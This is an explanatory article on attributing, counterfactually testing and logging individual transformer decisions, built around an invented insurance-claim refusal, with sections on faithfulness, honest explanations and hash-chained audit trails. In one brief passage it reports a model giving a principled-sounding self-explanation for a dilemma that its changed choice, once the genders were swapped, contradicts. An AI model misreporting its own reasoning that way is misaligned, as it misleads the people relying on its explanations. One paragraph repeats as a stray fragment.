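# Explaining individual decisions of transformer models: attribution, counterfactuals and logging

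## What there is to explain in a single transformer decision

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in text and computes, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most large language models are transformers, some with layers of another type mixed in. Companies and public bodies use them to write and, increasingly, to make judgments, such as which applicant to shortlist or whether an insurance claim should succeed. People affected by an output sometimes want to know why the model produced it, and explainable AI is the research field that tries to tell them.

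With older software, the request is fairly easy to meet. A programmer can open the claims system and point to the line that compares the number of days with 30. A transformer has no such line. It computes every output from the whole input text, using a large share of its billions of learned numbers whatever the subject.

### A refused claim

Take an insurer that has put a language model to work on claims. The case is fiction, and all its numbers are invented. The model's input begins with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), which asks for a single word, "refuse" or "approve". Then comes a letter from a claimant who reported a loss after 35 days. Three more texts follow:

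- P, a clause of the policy, which requires notice within 30 days;
- F, a text from the insurer's list of frequently asked questions, which repeats the 30-day rule;
- N, a note on an earlier claim.

All of this is the context, which is the model's entire input for one output, including any text it has already generated. P, F and N are context units, parts of the context that an explanation treats as single pieces. The decision is whichever of the two words the model gives the higher probability. With all three texts in the context, the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80, the insurer refuses the claim, and the claimant asks why.

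### From text to a probability

The software around the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers. Today's language models mostly use a simpler variant that only continues text, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. Each position in the text has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice, first in an attention step that brings in information from other positions, then in a feed-forward step that transforms what has arrived at that position. Researchers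 call the numbers at a given layer and position activations.

Attention is the step that lets clause P have any bearing on the answer at all. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they enter this formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product of a query with a key is a score for how well the two match. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key; Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax almost flat, so that training could hardly adjust it. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

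$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose three positions have the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, and dividing each by the sum gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output of the attention step is then 0.665 times the first value vector plus 0.245 times the second plus 0.090 times the third. The position with a score of 0 still gets nine percent of the weight. Only a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero. Transformers that generate text use that score to block every position later than the current one, while all earlier positions keep some weight.

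A transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, using units called heads that each have their own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Researchers dispute whether the heads' attention weights explain anything about a model's decision.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The same softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "refuse" and "approve" are the only tokens with non-negligible probability, a probability of 0.80 for "refuse" means that its logit is 1.39 higher than the logit for "approve", since 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20.

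A separate piece of software uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, either by taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, the insurer's system would approve this claim one time in five, and an honest explanation of a denial would have to include bad luck. The invented insurer always takes the more likely token, which removes the luck, but a small change in probability can still reverse the decision if it crosses 0.50.

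For answers longer than a word, the model appends the chosen token to the context and runs again. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, treat a language model as nothing more than this chain of conditional probabilities. The probability of a whole response $r_1,\dots,r_m$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$\Pr(r\mid p)=\Pr(r_1\mid p)\times\Pr(r_2\mid p,r_1)\times\dots\times\Pr(r_m\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{m-1})$$

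Their view deliberately ignores layers and heads, and for some purposes that is enough. Someone who can run the insurer's model again with texts taken out learns a good deal without ever looking inside. Doing so for every combination of P, F and N, with the system prompt and the letter always in place, takes eight runs:

| Texts present | Probability of "refuse" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | approve |
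| P | 0.55 | refuse |
| F | 0.55 | refuse |
| P and F | 0.55 | refuse |
| N | 0.30 | approve |
| P and N | 0.80 | refuse |
| F and N | 0.80 | refuse |
| P, F and N | 0.80 | refuse |

### Why no single place holds the reason

Because each layer adds its output to its input, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final logit as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward step and one for the vector that entered the first layer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also splits the attention terms by input token. This looks like the itemized account the claimant wants, with an amount for each entry.

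The entries contain more than the words at their positions. A head in layer 30 works on vectors that 29 layers have already mixed, so what it takes from the position of the word "days" is not simply the word "days". Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave small models short film reviews and looked for the direction in the activations that separates praise from complaint. In GPT-2 small, attention heads copied the sentiment of words such as "incredible" or "hated" to the neutral word "movie", and the final position drew on that word as well as on the originals. On a set of real reviews, erasing the sentiment direction removed 76 percent of the accuracy above chance, and the commas alone accounted for nearly half of that loss, although a comma expresses no sentiment itself. These are old models with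 at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the particular positions may not carry over to current ones, but no change in architecture since then has ruled the pattern out. In the insurance case, the last layers could well take the lateness of the notice from the position of a full stop.

Decisions are even harder to trace in many recent models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 27 model releases from 2026 and found that 17 were hybrids, which combine different kinds of attention or memory. One common design alternates the softmax attention described above with layers that compress all earlier text into a fixed-size summary, from which individual tokens cannot be retrieved. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has 48 layers, of which 36 are summarising layers and 12 use softmax attention, so three quarters of its layers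 have no attention weights over earlier tokens to inspect. All eleven high-performing open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared still have some layers with direct access to individual tokens.

Interactions between the texts are another problem, and would remain one even if every token kept its position. In the table, N raises the probability of "refuse" by 0.10 when no rule is present and by 0.25 when one is. The softmax doesn't explain this difference, since the two effects also differ in logits, at 0.54 and 1.19. P and F interact in the opposite way. Either one adds 0.35 to the bare case, and adding the other then has no further effect. So we can't say how much clause P contributed without specifying what else is in the context, and any method that gives each text a single attribution score has to decide how to divide their joint effects.

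Three units allow eight combinations, but twenty allow more than a million, and a real claims file could have hundreds of sentences. *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in long inputs, relies on the observation that a small number of interactions often drives a language model's output. When this is true, a search can find the important interactions without trying every combination. SPEX reconstructed model outputs about 20 percent more faithfully than competing methods. However, the pattern was observed across many outputs and may not hold for the one in dispute.

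A decision can also depend on text the model wrote itself. Suppose the insurer lets the model write a short paragraph of reasoning before the final word, and the paragraph includes the sentence "notice came five days late". That sentence is now part of the context, and "refuse" may depend on it more directly than on P. An investigator who deletes P but keeps the sentence is testing whether the clause still matters once the reasoning has been written. Deleting P and having the model write a new paragraph is a different experiment and can give a different result.

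Finally, the decision depends partly on things outside the context. With P, F and N all absent, the model still gives "refuse" 0.20, and part of that must come from in-weight knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. It uses such knowledge in the other rows too, since no document in the file states that 35 is more than 30.

It is hard to predict whether a model will answer from memory or from the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts that assert something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, but rewording the question without changing the facts in the prompt could shift the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers also asked the questions without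 the false statement and found that some small models that had seemed to follow the context had never learned the fact. An observer who sees only that an answer agrees with a document cannot tell whether the model relied on the document.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, instead varied the strength of the evidence in the context. From the weakest of their four settings to the strongest, the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave from memory fell from 33.7 to 17.1 percent, and the share that followed the context rose from 49.4 to 73.5 percent. The insurance table is simpler than this because the FAQ text adds nothing once the policy clause is there, whereas a real model might well refuse more readily when the same rule appears twice.

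### Three questions people mean by "why"

A "why" question about a decision can have more than one meaning. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to argue that people almost never want the complete cause of an event. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes selected from a very long list. A claimant who asks "why did you refuse?" most likely means "why didn't you approve?", but could also mean "why me, when my neighbour also reported late and got paid?". An answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

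Research on language models has mostly addressed three versions of the question. One is which parts of the input mattered, and by how much. Methods that answer it return attribution scores, in this case perhaps one each for P, F and N. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method relies on assumptions, because it has to define what it means for a part of the input to be absent and choose what to compare the actual input with. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, because most methods give the effect of actually changing an input only under further assumptions that studies rarely state.

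Another version of the question is what change would have altered the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes counterfactual explanation as looking for a changed input that leads to a specified other outcome, usually the opposite one. The table shows the effect of a few such changes. The claim is still refused if N is deleted, with "refuse" at 0.55, or if only P or only F is deleted. Deleting both P and F lowers "refuse" to 0.30, and the claim succeeds. The first two questions therefore have different answers for N, which added 0.25 to the probability of refusal but whose removal would not have rescued the claim. The table can't show whether reporting the loss a week earlier, probably the change the claimant cares about most, would have altered the result, because the letter was the same in all eight runs.

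The remaining question is what computation took place between input and output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a model as a pipeline from inputs to hidden representations to outputs. An explanation of this kind has to cover what information from the letter and the clause the activations carry, and how it affects the answer. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the small part of a network that handles a particular input. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a circuit with 1.3 percent of the model's connections recovered about 60 percent of its performance on average. That is impressive for such a small circuit, but it leaves about 40 percent unaccounted for, and a map of connections would help an engineer far more than a claimant.

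An explanation might also cover which training texts led the model to answer as it does. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that traces any group of generated tokens to input tokens, human-understandable concepts and training data. They designed the tracing into the architecture and training, so their result is little help to an insurer that already runs an ordinary model.

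Confusing these questions can easily lead to a bad explanation, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the insurer replies that it refused the claim because notice came after 35 days and the policy allows 30. The facts are correct, and the reply is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's decision, and this one omits the note on the earlier claim. With only the late notice and the rule, the model's probability of refusal was 0.55, and the note raised it to 0.80.

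## What makes an explanation faithful, plausible or honest

Most people who read the insurer's reply would accept it. Whether they should depends on how the model reached its answer, which they can't tell from the wording.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and wanted researchers to measure it separately from plausibility. They traced this use of "faithful" back to 1985. Other researchers had called the same quality fidelity, accountability or trustworthiness, and most papers didn't state which quality they were measuring. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's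 reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the two terms to self-explanations, a language model's own statements of why it answered as it did. They argue that training favours plausibility. A model first learns to continue text that people wrote, and then usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Neither stage compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. They imagine a model that predicts epilepsy and cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, when its prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor who finds the medical reasons sensible has no reason to investigate further. But they think the written-out multiplication is the better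 explanation for a student who asks why 5! is 120, even if the model had memorised the answer.

The insurer's reply, "You reported late", is a less extreme case than the epilepsy model. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. The reply implies that two concepts were influential, the late date and the 30-day rule. The eight runs support the influence of the rule, but all used the same date, so the influence of the date, which the claimant will notice most, is untested. The reply also omits note N, which was influential. It is therefore plausible, partly true and incomplete.

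Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to call the reply simply unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which might differ between tasks or groups of inputs.

### What an explanation has to be true of

Researchers can accept these definitions and still disagree about what "the model's true reasoning process" is. There are at least three serious views.

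The most demanding requirement is that an explanation match the model's internal computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. If an explanation $E$ is an algorithm that predicts activations $s_i$ at each layer $i$, it is explanatorily faithful to the extent that $s_i$ is close to the model's actual activations $x_i$ over a stated range of inputs. The argument for this stricter standard is that two procedures can agree on every case tested and disagree on the next. One model might compare 35 with 30. Another might react to the apology for lateness in the claimant's letter, and would refuse a punctual claimant who apologised for something else.

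An explanation is usually far simpler than the network, so whoever gives it has to say which activations correspond to which step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires both a "what", the high-level algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the correspondence as causal, so the algorithm must also match the network under interventions. They acknowledge that it is an open question which correspondences to allow. This is a weakness of the view, because with enough freedom in choosing the correspondence, a great many algorithms could seem to fit the same network.

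a real cost of the view, since with enough freedom in drawing the correspondence, a great many algorithms could seem to fit the same network.

A second group of researchers asks only that an explanation be true of the model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient and not in another who differs only in age, an explanation of either diagnosis should mention age. This quality is called simulatability, and anyone who can run the model can test for it without looking inside. Testing for it also reveals unfaithful explanations that sound principled. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive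 on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were exchanged.

A weakness of simulatability tests is that the result depends on who predicts and on which inputs count as related. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model acting as judge. Even a perfectly accurate explanation would fail if the predictor could not follow it. If the related inputs are too different from the original, the predictor has to guess what else the model knows.

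The third view starts from the person affected. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy: people need to be able to understand the rules that govern them and to get mistakes corrected. One of her examples is a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a proprietary model's output and could find nobody to explain why. She holds that people are owed both causal explanations, which state what caused a decision, and normative ones, which give the reasons in its favour. The teachers needed to know the rules and enough of the causes to spot an error, so a map of activations would have been of no use to them.

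The philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg, whose 2025 paper MINT Research summarises, argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, yet every highlight is false as an account of the model. Someone contesting a decision usually needs a true explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, warn that an unfaithful explanation can lead litigants to focus on factors that barely mattered.

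How faithful the explanation "You reported late, and the policy allows 30 days" is depends on which view we apply. An observer who took it as a rule and predicted "refuse" whenever P or F was present would get all eight decisions in the insurance table right, so by that measure it is perfectly faithful. The same observer would expect removing N to leave the probability unchanged, and would be wrong by 0.25. As an account of the computation, the explanation is incomplete at best, because something inside the model carries information from N to the answer and the explanation leaves this out.

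A rule and a date that she can check are useful to the claimant. But suppose she has a hospital letter that would lower the probability of "refuse" by 0.10, whether or not the note N is in the file. With N in the file, the letter lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.70 and she loses. Without N, the letter lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 and she wins, but she can't try to get N struck out if nobody has mentioned it.

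The claimant's needs are a good guide to which true statements to include in an explanation, but the evidence that those statements are true has to come from the model's behaviour or its internals. Evidence from either source supports only claims about that source.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary if the decision would have been different without it. It is sufficient if it produces the decision even when the other candidate causes are absent. With the letter and system prompt in place, clause P is sufficient for refusal, because "refuse" gets 0.55 with P alone. P isn't necessary, because the FAQ text F also produces refusal when P is absent. Having the 30-day rule in at least one of P and F is both necessary and sufficient. The note N is neither necessary nor sufficient.

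Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that turn these ideas into matters of degree. Write $p(S)$ for the probability of "refuse" when only the texts in the set $S$ are present, $A$ for all the texts, and $E$ for the texts that an explanation names. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(A)-p(A\setminus E),\qquad \text{sufficiency gap}=p(A)-p(E)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the named texts are removed, so a high value is good. The sufficiency gap is how far the named texts fall short on their own, so a low value is good. The insurance case gives these values:

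| Texts the explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| N | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| P and F | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| P and N | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| P, F and N | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Clause P has a comprehensiveness of zero, as if it had played no part, because F compensates for its removal. P and N alone reproduce the full score of 0.80, but a claimant who got both struck out would still lose, with a score of 0.55. An explanation that reports only comprehensiveness or only sufficiency can easily mislead.

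Which cause to name also depends on the contrast in the question. The answer to "Why refuse and not approve?" is that the file contained a 30-day rule, since the model refuses in every run that includes one and approves in both runs that don't. The note N answers a different question, "Why 0.80 and not 0.55?" If the claimant asks why her neighbour got paid despite reporting late, the note can't fully explain the difference, because the model refuses her claim even without it. The neighbour's letter may have been different, or the software may never have put the rule into the context for the neighbour's claim.

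### Why agreement with people is the wrong test

A common way to grade explanations is to have people mark the evidence for an answer and then count how often the explanation picks out the same words. Claims handlers given this file would probably mark clause P and the date in the letter, so "you reported late" would get a perfect score. But the words they mark show what ought to justify a refusal, not what the model used.

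Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out using human judgement or human-marked answers to test faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. The problem is worst when the model is wrong. If it had refused the claim solely because of the note, a faithful explanation would name the note and score badly against the handlers' marks, while a false one that named the clause would score well. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such marks are an unreliable measure even of plausibility, because people explain the same decision differently and experts see flaws that lay readers miss.

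*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, found a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a measure of faithfulness on two datasets. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even a well-established correlation would show only a general tendency, so it would be little help in judging whether the explanation of a single disputed refusal is faithful.

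Tests that change the input and rerun the model are better, but they have assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three in the literature:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

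Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may answer from knowledge stored in its weights after the relevant words are removed. The assumption of independence already fails in the insurance table, because P and F can substitute for each other. Rerunning the model still has value, but a removal test only supports a statement about what happened when part of the input was removed. Claiming that "the model reasoned as follows" requires further evidence.

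### What explanations do to acceptance

Plausibility matters because explanations change how people respond to a decision. In a study described in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

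The two kinds of explanation had nearly the same effect on appeals, with a drop of 0.80 for a description of how the system works and 0.93 for an account of the recommendation itself. The researchers found that a sense of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. The release reports no test of whether the explanations were true, and participants had no way to find out under the design as described. False explanations might well have reduced appeals too, in which case some people would give up appeals they should have won.

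Earlier work on trust found a similar effect. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that making the AI's decisions more interpretable narrows the gap. But Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, reports an online experiment with 929 participants on AI systems that allocate resources. Whether the outcome was favourable was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance. The Dublin experiment couldn't show the effect of the outcome because everyone in it lost.

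It also measured intentions about an imagined case, and people with a real claim at stake may behave differently. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

### A working definition of honesty

If complete faithfulness is out of reach and plausibility is easy to produce, the insurer needs a standard it can actually meet. An explanation is honest if the people who give it claim no more than they tested, say how they tested it, and name what they left out. Honesty in this sense belongs to the people and their evidence. A lucky guess about the model could be faithful without being honest, and an honest explanation can be far from complete. An honest version of the insurer's reply might read:

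> The model gave refusal a probability of 0.80. We ran it again with every combination of the policy clause, the FAQ text and the note on your earlier claim. It refused in all six runs that included the 30-day rule and approved in the two that did not. Removing only the note lowered the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.55 but did not change the decision. We did not test an earlier reporting date or other changes to your letter, and we did not examine the model's internal computation.

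## Recording what the model was given

The insurer can write its honest reply only because it can still reassemble the input behind the refusal. Suppose the claimant complains in January about an October refusal, and someone has rewritten the FAQ text in between. The insurer can still run the model eight times and get eight probabilities, but they will be for a different input from the one the model was given in October. Removing texts, changing the input and inspecting activations all require the original context, so an operator who loses it can't use any of these methods to explain the decision.

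Many operators could not reconstruct what their model was given. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need the model version, prompt templates and sampling settings in use at the time. In many real deployments, according to the paper, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

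### What to record, and what fails without it

The most important item to record is the exact token sequence, from the start of the system prompt to the last token before the answer. Copies of the letter and the three texts are not enough, because software called a chat template joins everything into one sequence and adds special tokens to mark where each part begins and who wrote it. Some templates also add a default instruction or the current date. If the insurer's template adds the date, a rerun in January gives the model a January date, which could matter a good deal in a dispute about lateness. Storing the token numbers also preserves the original sequence if a later version of the tokenizer splits the same text differently.

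P, F and N probably reached the context through a search of the insurer's documents. If the log lists them only by title, a reader can find only the current versions. Ojewale and colleagues want operators to treat prompts and search indexes as versioned assets, with every change traceable to a person and a time. This works if the old versions are kept and the log shows which excerpts the search returned. Such records would also help with the case of the neighbour who reported late and got paid, because the log of his claim would show whether the 30-day rule was ever in the context.

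Tool results, meaning whatever other software returns when the model calls it, need the same treatment. If the model looked up the reporting date in a database and got 35 days, the log should hold the answer as well as the query, since someone may correct the database later.

When a context exceeds the model's limit, software drops the oldest parts or replaces them with a summary. Suppose it cuts the second page of the claimant's letter, which explains that she was in hospital. The page is still in the case file, so everyone assumes that the model received it. Only a record of the shortened context would reveal the mistake. A summary also can't be reliably recreated later, because a model usually writes it and may word it differently the next time.

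The model's name is weak evidence of which model ran, since people reuse names. An insurer that runs the model on its own machines can instead store a hash of the file that holds the learned numbers. A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from any data. With a good function, changing one character of the data gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

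The meaning of a logged probability depends on sampling settings such as temperature, the number by which the software divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the lead of 1.39 that "refuse" has over "approve" gives a probability of 0.80. At 0.5, the lead doubles and the probability becomes 0.94. The same model state can therefore produce either value, so the log needs to include the temperature. If the software draws tokens at random, the log also needs the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Even with the same seed, the same input can give a different output because of how the hardware does arithmetic.

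The record should include everything the model wrote, including any reasoning before the final word. It should also include the token probabilities, mainly to check later reruns. A rerun that gives "refuse" at 0.62 has not reproduced the October decision, but an insurer that stored only the word could not detect the difference.

The claimant, however, received the insurer's decision, which may differ from the model's. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are insufficient when people and AI make decisions together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. If a handler refused the claim for her own reasons, even a careful analysis of the model would not explain the refusal. The log should therefore also record who acted on the output, when, and what they changed.

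There is usually no need to store activations, because a rerun can compute them again from the token IDs. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, storing one vector per layer for each token in a 20,000-token file takes about 26 gigabytes. The token IDs for the same file take 80 kilobytes, so the IDs for a million claim files of that length fit on a cheap disk.

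For the invented refusal, a short record might look like this, with hashes cut to four characters:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Record and time | 4172; 6 October 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Model | Claims model 3.1 on the insurer's machines; file hash 9c41 |
| Chat template | Version 12; adds no date |
| Exact input | 1,184 token numbers in the restricted store; hash 5be0 |
| Context units | System prompt version 7; letter; P; F as of 2 October 2026; N; start and end position of each |
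| Tool results | None |
| History | Nothing cut or summarised |
| Sampling | Most likely token; no seed |
| Output | "refuse" |
| Probabilities at temperature 1 | "refuse" 0.80; "approve" 0.20 |
| Human action | Record 4175: handler confirmed at 09:15:02 without opening the letter |
| Hash of record 4171 | a713 |
| Hash of this record | 02df |

If the record is genuine, it proves what went into the model and what came out, but not why the model produced that output. It lists the note N along with every other context unit, but it doesn't show that N raised the probability by 0.25 or that P and F could replace each other. The record corresponds to one row of the eight-row insurance table, the row with all three texts present, and the insurer has to run the model again to get the other seven. Ojewale and colleagues accept the same limit for their own design, which they describe as offering traceability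 "but not causal explanation".

### What a hosted model keeps out of the record

Many operators send text to a provider's servers and receive text back. Because they do not have the model itself, they cannot fill in some of the fields in the sample record.

An insurer that uses a model hosted by a provider can't record the exact input with certainty. The provider applies the chat template on its own machines and may add instructions that the insurer never sees. It is still worth logging the messages the insurer sent, but the insurer can't claim that they are the whole context. If the provider added a prompt about insurance or legal disputes, the insurer can't remove it in any test it runs.

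Hidden reasoning leaves a larger gap. Some providers return only a summary of the text a model writes before its answer, and some return none of it. The answer may depend heavily on this text, but the insurer cannot read it or delete parts of it to see whether the answer changes. A summary is not a substitute, because it was not in the context when the model chose its answer.

The model may also change without notice. A general model name often points to the current version, so operators should request a dated version where the provider offers one. Even then, they rely on the provider's word that filters, number formats and serving software have stayed the same. Ojewale and colleagues point out that vendors may keep patching or retraining a model long after deployment. An operator can detect some changes by sending the same test inputs every day and logging the answers. A sudden shift suggests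 something changed, though it won't show what. Once the provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can rerun its decisions.

Withheld probabilities are the easiest gap to work around. If the provider allows random sampling at a temperature of 1, the operator can send the same request $n$ times and count the refusals. The standard error of the estimated probability $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

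With a true probability of 0.80 and 100 runs, the standard error is 0.04, so the count will usually fall between 72 and 88. That is enough to distinguish 0.80 from 0.55, but distinguishing 0.55 from 0.50, where the decision flips, takes nearly 400 runs. The insurer has to do the runs while the model version is still available, preferably on the day of the decision.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for evidence that an organisation will not share. The organisation publishes a digitally signed reference to a record, together with hashes and version identifiers, and keeps the contents private. A provider could do this for hidden reasoning. If a court later ordered it to disclose the text, the hash would be evidence that the text was the original. But this depends on the provider's cooperation, which an operator is more likely to get before signing a contract than after a complaint.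 In the meantime, the log field should at least read "reasoning not supplied", so that nobody later takes an empty field to mean that the model did not reason.

### Detecting changes to the record

The insurer controls the log and has a stake in the dispute. A claimant might reasonably wonder whether someone removed an awkward note after she complained. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable by making each record's hash depend on the one before:

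1. The software chooses a fixed starting value.
2. It joins this value to the first record, computes a hash of the two together, and stores the hash with the record.
3. For each later record, it joins the previous hash to the new record and hashes the result.
4. An auditor repeats the calculation from the start and compares every result with the stored hash.

Written as a formula, with $H$ for the hash function, $r_i$ for record number $i$ and $\|$ for joining,

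$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

A toy hash function shows the effect. Suppose each record $r_i$ holds only a probability of refusal in percent, and its hash $h_i$ is the remainder when $10h_{i-1}+r_i$ is divided by 97. With a starting value of 7 and the records 12, 80 and 45, the hashes are 82, 27 and 24. If a forger changes the 80 to 55, the second hash should be 2, but the stored one is 27, so the check fails. If the forger also replaces the 27 with 2, the third hash should be 65, but the stored one is 24, so the check still fails. To hide a change, the forger has to recompute every hash from the changed record onward.

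Anyone who controls the whole log, including the insurer, can do that quickly. Cutting records off the end is even easier, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, acknowledges that its own check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. Replaying the chain can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain ended, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

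*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), on a memory system for AI agents, stores the chain's length and last hash in a separate file, which reveals missing records as long as the file is intact. Since the file is on the same machine, a determined insider could change both. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, goes further by periodically computing one hash for a whole batch of records and getting a timestamp for it from an outside service. If the toy insurer had sent the number 24 to such a service in October, it could not present a chain ending in 65 in January. (In the toy, a forger could easily find other records that end in 24. With SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use, there are $2^{256}$ possible hashes.)

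A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it. If a fault left N out of the log at the time, every hash will still match, and an outside timestamp will only confirm the date of the incomplete record. A chain also does not reveal decisions that the software never logged.

### An audit trail for the whole system

A record of one refusal doesn't show how the system came to be configured that way. For example, the search may have started adding notes on earlier claims only a week before, and the claimant's probability would have been 0.55 in September. Ojewale and colleagues cover this history with an audit trail, which they define as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who authorised them.

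The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters report events such as the end of a training run, a new deployment or a changed prompt template. People also record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing, each with a named owner and a reason. The storage layer puts all of these events into one append-only hash chain. The third layer lets auditors verify the chain, filter it by model or deployment, and export part of it. An investigator could then find out when the notes entered the search, who approved the change, and whether anyone tested it first.

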